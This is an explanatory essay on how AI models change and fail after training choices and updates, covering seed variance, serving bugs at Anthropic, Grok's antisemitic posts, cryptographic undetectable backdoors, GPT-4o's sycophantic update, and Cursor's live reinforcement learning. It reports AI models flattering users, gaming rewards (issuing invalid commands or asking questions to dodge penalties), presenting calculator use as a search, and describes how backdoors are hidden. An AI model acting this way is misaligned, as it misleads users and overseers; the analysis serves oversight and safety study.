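Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied a system that turns speech into text. It has an encoder that processes the sound, a language model that writes the words, and a small part that connects the two. They removed layers from the 32-layer encoder two at a time and retrained the connecting part each time. The table shows the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words.

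| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 24.5 |

Removing two layers improved the average error rate, but the rate rose significantly for Black speakers, who already had the highest. No other group had a significant increase. With eight layers removed, the system got about half of Black speakers' words wrong.

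The gap grew partly because the whole system got worse. Error rates nearly doubled for both Asian and Black speakers, so the rate for Black speakers remained about twice that for Asian speakers. In two smaller versions of the system, removing the first two layers visibly worsened the average error rate, so an engineer would have had some warning. In tests on a different English dataset, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

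Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, with the same random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Their statistical test accounts for which recordings were in the test set, but not for variation between seeds. Part of the small rise for Black speakers after the first cut could therefore be due to the choice of seed.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

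Such luck can have large effects. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), researchers mostly at Google repeatedly trained models on the same data with the same code, changing only the seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test examples. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which check behavior those examples don't cover.

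Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one.

Medical models varied too. The researchers fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease from pictures of the retina. Two of them estimated risk equally reliably for the four types of camera in the training data, but one was clearly more reliable than the other for a fifth type. Ten models for skin conditions also differed in how well they did on particular skin types, although only one of these differences was hard to explain by small samples.

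D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, with five random seeds, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. To look for stereotypes, they checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and compared the results with the real share of women in each. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. All 100 models did similarly well at the main task, and accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping, so a developer could have picked one of the less stereotyped models with little loss of accuracy.

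These results count against the data-first view less than they seem to. D'Amour and colleagues attribute many such failures to training data that don't contain enough information to favor the right pattern, just as North's records weren't enough to determine whether the bank's cutoff should be 3.5 or 4. A data reviewer could notice that a type of camera was missing, and adding pictures from it would probably make the models more alike. But no review of the data or the code could show which of ten possible models the developer ended up with, so someone has to run the stress tests on the model intended for release and repeat them after retraining.

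Later work on language models suggests that data and chance affect different things. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases, the errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. When a model was fine-tuned on the same data with three different random seeds, some of these biases nearly vanished in one resulting model and were much stronger in another, but the averages across seeds closely followed the original model's results. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models with different seeds agreed less about rare words than common ones. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not.

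### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

A finished model needs other software to receive requests, run the weights on suitable chips and choose each word of the reply. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs in this software made the answers of several Claude models worse. The weights and the training data were not the cause, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

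From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the problem much worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server.

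**Corrupted output.** On August 25, Anthropic engineers introduced a faulty setting on servers that used Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never have appeared. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and others got obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

**Dropped words.** In December 2024, Anthropic found a bug in the software that picks each word of a reply according to the model's probabilities. The software sometimes discarded the most likely word because some steps calculated more precisely than others. For example, if two words had probabilities of 0.4104 and 0.4101, a step that rounded both to 0.410 might treat the second as the most likely while another step chose the first. Engineers added a workaround.

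In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely words, and for certain workload sizes this method gave completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on what the chip had just done or whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to two other models. Anthropic switched to an exact method. The company did not report what share of requests was affected by this bug or by the corrupted output.

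Anthropic had tested its changes with standard benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says the benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests would also have made it hard to see. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions, that the model normally gets 80% right, and that the routing bug spoils half of the correct answers it touches:

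1,000 × 0.008 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 3 lost answers

This lowers the score by 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a score like this by about 1.3 points. In the worst hour, the same calculation gives 64 lost answers, which anyone would notice. But engineers would have seen that drop only if they had been running the benchmark on the live system at the time, and Anthropic didn't promise to do this continuously until afterward.

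Users noticed the decline first, but their reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different systems. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

Reviewing the data could not have caught any of these three problems. Code review could in principle have caught the routing error and the faulty setting. It would have been much less likely to catch the cause of the dropped words, because the engineers had a sensible reason to remove the workaround and the remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips.

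### The instructions that changed Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Some of the posts contained Nazi references that no user had asked for. xAI blamed software and instructions outside the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company traced the posts to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7.

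The update reactivated old instructions that Grok received along with users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes several, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these led Grok to ignore its core values to be more engaging, so a hateful post could get a hateful reply. The instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI then deleted the old code and said it would publish Grok's new standing instructions.

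Reading the instructions would have helped in this case, because they were a few lines of plain English. A reviewer could not have predicted the exact posts but had good reason to ask for a test with hateful messages before the update went live, and such a test would have taken little effort.

xAI had supposedly already tightened its reviews. In May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after what the company called an "unauthorized modification" of its instructions, and xAI promised checks to prevent changes without review. Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks what those checks were, and whether tests before either update had shown any warning signs.

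The explanation may also be incomplete. Instructions to be blunt and match a user's tone contain no antisemitism, so the model must have learned how to write antisemitic posts from its training data. Different training might have made it refuse. To separate the effects of the instructions and the training, xAI could have given the old instructions to other models, and given Grok the same hateful posts without the instructions.

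A related fault came from text that Grok read while in use. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok 4, a newer version, gave its surname as "MechaHitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier posts. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the instructions again. A review of the training data could not have found the meme if it had not been written by then.

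### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Anthropic's bugs and Grok's instructions were mistakes, and people noticed them within days or weeks. Someone who controls the training process could cause harm on purpose and hide it far better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants advice on how to change a few digits of their application to guarantee approval.

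The researchers prove that such a backdoor can escape every efficient test, meaning any test a computer could finish in a reasonable time even for a large model. Their two constructions give different guarantees.

One method works with any model and uses digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several amounts, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision.

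Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature. If there were one valid signature of 128 binary digits for each message, a random attempt would succeed with a probability of

1 ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

A cleverer tester would do no better in practice without breaking the signature scheme, even after seeing other applicants' signatures. This proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

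The signature check is still part of the model, however, and the researchers did not try to hide it. An expert who examined the model's structure might recognize it but couldn't produce an input that set it off.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The other construction withstands inspection of the complete model and its training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

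w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Here x stands for the applicant's details, and a positive total means approval. The g's and b's are fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the w's.

The dishonest trainer uses the right data and the right algorithm but draws the random numbers from a special source. They look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to x shifts the quantity inside each pair of outer brackets by about one half, apart from whole numbers, which make no difference to a cosine. Since

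cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term changes sign, and so does the total. An application that scored −0.8 now scores about 0.8, and the bank approves it.

A tester would have to solve certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, to distinguish these numbers from honestly generated ones. Cryptographers think these problems are infeasible to solve, and use them as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The researchers also give a similar construction for another simple network, under a different assumption.

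This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can subtract one from the other, find the key, and use it on any application.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result doesn't show that any real model has such a backdoor, or that every backdoor is impossible to find. The proof that a backdoor can be hidden even from testers who can inspect everything covers only networks with a single layer of random features. Developers normally adjust all the weights of much deeper networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the starting numbers would survive that training. The result also depends on unproven assumptions about cryptography, although banks and governments rely on similar ones.

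*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same cryptographic protection. The model has to learn a rule for telling triggers from ordinary inputs using labeled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples of both can learn the rule by running the same training, and a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

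Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The defender could also recover the secret rule when it was easy enough for the models to learn. With a cryptographically hard rule, the attack worked no better than chance.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to get before an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. But it shows an important difference between poisoning the data and controlling the training. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models had to teach the trigger through examples, whereas the bank's dishonest supplier can put a secret into the random numbers or directly into the weights.

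The bank therefore has to control how the supplier trains the model, as well as check the data and test the result. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods by which a supplier could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. For example, the bank could supply them, or several parties, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Producing such proofs takes considerably more computation than training alone.

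Treating the model afterward is less dependable. The bank could continue the training itself, but the researchers show how to rebuild any network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. It could also add random noise to each application and average the model's answers, which cancels small adjustments. The noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the adjustments are, and too much of it would spoil the bank's decisions on honest applications.

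Verified training suits a bank that knows exactly which algorithm it wants and is only renting computers. If the bank is also paying for expertise, it can't specify the training method in advance, because it is paying someone else to design it. Goldwasser and colleagues left that problem for future work.

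## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Companies that run chatbots have more to check than a bank that buys one loan model, because they keep replacing their models and each replacement can behave differently in ways nobody intended. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced anger and other negative emotions.

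OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 and is longer, covering the training, the tests and the decision to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, differs from the company's version in places.

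### What changed in training

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate each reply. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

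An invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much the ratings count:

| Share of the reward that comes from users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
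| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two teams each propose a change that raises the share from 20% to 30%, each team can test its own change and find that training still favors honesty. When the company adopts both changes, the share reaches 40% and training starts to favor flattery.

The new reward used a thumbs-up as a proxy for a helpful reply, as the hospital score used cost as a proxy for illness. The code worked as its programmers intended and the ratings came from real users, so confirming those two facts would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer could have checked the proxy by comparing the ratings of flattering replies with those of accurate ones.

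### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

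OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. This test had the same weakness as testing South's loan model on decisions by South's officers, because it judged HH by users' approval, which had also helped to train it.

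The warning came from expert testers who chat with each new model before release. According to OpenAI, some of them thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees described a more specific warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. On either account, managers had to weigh a few people's impressions against favorable numbers, and they went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

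### A rollback to a version with the same fault

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

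The previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it probably accounts for few of these cases, and the reporting can't show how many a less agreeable model would have prevented.

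A company that compares each update only with the one before can drift a long way without noticing. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. Suppose each of five updates makes a model 10% more flattering, and testers accept a change of that size:

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

The fifth version flatters users 61% more than the original, although no single step looked alarming. Testers therefore need to compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

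### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates.

OpenAI did add a sycophancy test, but Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, had told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing the problem would require substantial changes to training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the next major model, describes such a change, in which OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users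 and 75% less common for paying users. However, if the same automated grader supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, some of the improvement may only show that the model had learned to produce replies that the grader scored well.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a card for another ChatGPT update. The card's contents list includes a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot but no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't use that card to follow the score from one update to the next.

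OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. In August 2025 it said that it was making GPT-5 "warmer" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how the new touches of praise differed from flattery. The following month, the head of ChatGPT explained a test that switched some emotional conversations to a different model, but only after users had reacted strongly (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives safety results for an update that improved replies to people in distress, appeared on October 27, more than three weeks after the update.

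The promise to block a release over a model's behavior is the hardest to check. A system card describes a model that was released, so it can't show how many others the company held back.

### How a taste for goblins spread

In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the principle "changing anything changes everything". In ordinary software, programmers can often confine a change to one part of the program. But in a trained model, the same weights contribute to many behaviors, so a new input, more data or a different training setting can alter results that nobody meant to change.

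As one remedy for sycophancy, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities, which arrived with GPT-5. Dataconomy (2025) quotes the company as saying that all of them met its internal standard for sycophancy. OpenAI trained the model to adopt one of them, called Nerdy, by rewarding a playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward happened to favor replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

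By November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI later found that responses written with the Nerdy instructions made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Although the reward applied only to Nerdy, goblins also became more common during training in responses written without those instructions, and by nearly the same proportion.

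OpenAI had also fine-tuned later models on replies written by earlier ones. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so engineers had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress such mentions.

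The goblins did little harm, but a more dangerous habit could spread the same way. A reviewer reading a single example would have had no reason to reject it. Comparing word frequencies in the new and older data might have revealed the pattern earlier. OpenAI first looked for goblins because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to check for them.

### When users' ratings train the next model

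Ratings can form a feedback loop too, because users can rate only the replies the current model writes, and people who leave the product stop rating it. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 100 users like flattery and 50 don't. A flattering update drives away 20 of those who don't. In the next round of ratings, 50 of the remaining 80 users (62.5%) favor flattery, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company trains on these ratings, the next version will flatter users more.

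OpenAI's accounts don't show that GPT-4o went through several rounds of this, so the goblins are better evidence of a loop. But dropping the thumbs signal would not have removed all such pressure, since the company also chooses between versions by how users respond. When GPT-5 was less agreeable, some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

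### Counting what an update breaks

An update can improve a model's average score while making it worse for many people. The negative flip rate measures this:

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

Suppose a new version of the bank's model raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. Testers run both versions on the same applications and find the following:

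| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 87% | 3% | 90% |
| Old model wrong | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The negative flip rate is 3%, so among 10,000 applicants the new model misjudges 300 whom the old model judged correctly. Another 5% of cases improved, for a net gain of 2 percentage points. If all 300 belonged to a group that made up 10% of applicants, and none of the improvements were in that group, accuracy for the group would fall by 30 points while overall accuracy rose. An update that fixed 2% of cases and broke none would give the same overall accuracy.

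OpenAI now compares some versions case by case. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes giving the old and new models the same difficult prompts and applying McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where the two results differ. With 1,000 applications, the example above has 50 improvements and 30 new errors. If the update made no overall difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 100 applications, the split is 5 to 3, and that probability rises to about 73%. The test also detects only a net change, so it would show no difference if an update fixed 30 cases and broke 30 others.

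The August 2026 card compares a run of ChatGPT updates over about three months. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies on three of its deliberately difficult tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

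All three scores fell significantly between June and August, reversing part of the earlier gains. OpenAI released the August model anyway. It noted that online experiments had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

In April 2025, the company had also relied on online results over a warning. This time its online check measured harmful replies, which are much better evidence than whether users were pleased, but it could still miss a small increase in a rare failure. For example, if bad replies rose from 30 to 33 in every 100,000, the company could not distinguish the increase from chance with a sample of 100,000 replies.

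### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to forecast how a new model will behave in ordinary use, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, strips out identifying details, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. A language model then counts how many replacements break each of a set of rules. After release, the company can compare the forecast with the model's actual behavior.

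Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They looked at kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Where they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

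Its estimates of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would match the previous model's. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, such as tools that behave differently. Engineers may be able to fix these differences.

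Ordinary conversations brought out the flattering replies, so replaying such conversations could have produced them before April 2025. Someone would still have had to decide that flattery was a fault and write a rule to count it. The method also can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure slightly rarer than that could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

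Even the measuring tools change between releases. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

### When customers fine-tune a model

OpenAI chooses when to replace ChatGPT's model and can test each replacement first. Such scheduled retraining gives outsiders a definite version to examine. US rules for medical software, for example, let manufacturers get some planned changes approved in advance. Fine-tuning by a customer is harder to control because it creates a model that the original developer never tested for safety.

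A customer can weaken a model's safety training by accident. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) cites 2023 experiments in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots from Meta and OpenAI on widely used collections of harmless instructions. The chatbots then complied with more harmful requests than before. Training on Wikipedia articles similarly weakened the circuit-breaking safeguard.

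The likely reason is that training on harmless data doesn't penalize a model for losing its refusals. Suppose a store fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 exchanges about deliveries. None contains a dangerous request, so the loss is the same whether or not the model would refuse one. Training can therefore change the refusals as a side effect of making the model better at discussing deliveries.

A reviewer could correctly approve all 5,000 exchanges. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests, which repeat the original safety tests on the new version. A customer may not have those tests, so a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service is often better placed to run them.

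### Training on live use

Some companies train their products on user behavior almost continuously. When GPT-5 launched, a router chose which model answered each question, and OpenAI was training that router on signals such as when users switched models. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains the models themselves this way. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the model behind Cursor's code suggestions receives more than 400 million requests a day and is trained on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

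Cursor has extended the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since released newer versions, so these figures don't describe the current model.

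Twice, the training rewarded behavior that Cursor did not want:

- **Broken commands.** Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, since it then received no penalty. Cursor began counting these examples as failures.
- **Too many questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits that the model made. Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

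A code reviewer could have found the rule that discarded invalid commands and asked what the model would learn from it. The second fault would have been harder to predict because asking questions is often the right thing to do. It became obvious only when engineers tracked the model's behavior over time.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use than in simulations, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is plausible for a missing edit, which a programmer sees immediately. It is less plausible when users like the fault, as many people in the GPT-4o trial did, or can't see it. An unnoticed security flaw may remain in a program for years, and the edit that introduced it would count as successful under Cursor's measure.

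Frequent releases also leave less time for problems to emerge. OpenAI took two days after releasing the GPT-4o update to conclude that the model's behavior was unacceptable. At its fastest pace, Cursor could release nine versions in that time, each trained partly on how people had used the one before. Engineers who then found a fault would need saved copies of all nine to find out where it began. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks and to receive feedback from users only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be clearer because it will concern finished work, but it will also take longer to arrive.

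## Rules on training data in China and the European Union

Cursor and OpenAI decide for themselves how to check their training data. China and the European Union have both written rules for such data. A Chinese standard sets numerical limits, such as the share of bad content allowed in a source. The EU's AI Act lists qualities that the data must have and leaves developers to judge whether their data have them.

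### China's 5% limit

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to companies that offer the public text, images, audio or video made by generative AI. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction lists the registration of AI services among its uses, so a company that needs to register has good reason to follow it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

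A developer goes through four steps:

1. **Sample the source.** A source can be a website, a data supplier or a published dataset. If more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect it.
2. **Sample the collected data.** If more than 5% of what came from a source is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not train on it. This second sample matters because a crawler may pick up different pages from the ones the developer looked at.
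3. **Filter everything.** The developer removes bad content from all the remaining data, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. **Check the result.** For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

The figures in the last step come from an appendix of reference methods. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) repeats them in the main text of a companion standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

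Developers must also keep records of where data came from. They need a license for open datasets, a contract for purchased data and permission to use what their own users type. They may not collect pages whose owners have blocked crawlers. For text written by another AI model, the companion standard requires a record of the service, its version and the date. This record would help someone investigate traits that spread from one model to another, as in the owl experiment. However, it doesn't include the instructions the other model was given.

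Labelers must pass a test before they start, and they can't review their own labels. If a check finds a wrong label in a batch, the developer must have the batch relabeled. A reviewer must check every label meant to make the model safer.

The definition of a source lets developers treat a whole web archive as one published dataset. The 5% limit then applies to the archive's average, so a website full of bad content can get past the first two steps. Developers have a strong reason to group websites this way, because the companion standard requires each source to supply at least 1% of its type of data. If every website counted as a source, a developer could use no more than 100 websites for all its Chinese text.

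### Political speech and discrimination

The source limit covers 29 kinds of content in four groups.

| Group | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
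| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |

Political speech therefore counts toward the same 5% as racial abuse. A developer might have to reject a news archive because 6% of its articles harm China's image, just as it would a forum where 6% of posts contain ethnic slurs. CSET (2025), a summary of several Chinese standards, concludes that a 2024 draft of this one was mainly about preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Since one pass rate covers everything, a score of 97% doesn't show how much of the remaining 3% is discriminatory.

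The standard also calls for checking documents for discriminatory content, which is different from checking for algorithmic bias. Hiring records can favor men without containing any sexist sentences. To find out whether a chatbot trained on them rates women lower, a tester could give it pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, but the standard does not require this.

### Code audits, backdoor checks and test questions

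China's standard requires code review as well as data review. Developers must regularly audit the security of their code and of the software frameworks they use. They must also test the finished model on at least 1,000 questions designed to draw out bad content, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The appendix adds a refusal test. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject. Developers must repeat their assessment after important updates.

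Developers must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors. The assessor checks that the developer has a method and has kept records of using it, but not whether the method would find a planted backdoor. The standard suggests removing any backdoor through fine-tuning or "machine unlearning", a technique meant to make a model forget something specific. Fine-tuning has had mixed results in experiments.

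The rule on poisoned data is weaker. SAMR's companion standard describes two kinds of attack, one that makes a model worse in general and one that makes it give wrong answers to particular inputs. It says developers "should" look for both, but this check is optional in the assessment, so a developer can pass without doing it.

### What a sample of 4,000 can find

Sampling works well for content that is common. In 4,000 random documents from a source with exactly 5% bad content, a reviewer can expect to find:

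4,000 × 0.05 = 200 bad documents

The final check allows up to 160 bad documents in a sample of 4,000. If 5% of the filtered data were still bad, the sample would usually contain between about 173 and 227 bad documents, and the data would pass only about 0.2% of the time. If 3% were bad, the data would almost always pass.

The standard sets no minimum sample for judging a source, however. Suppose a developer reads only 20 documents and rejects the source if at least two are bad, since one in 20 is exactly 5%. A source with 10% bad content would get through with a probability of

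0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39

About four times in ten, the developer would accept a source with twice the permitted amount. An assessor who checked the developer's records would see a result of 5% or less and find nothing wrong.

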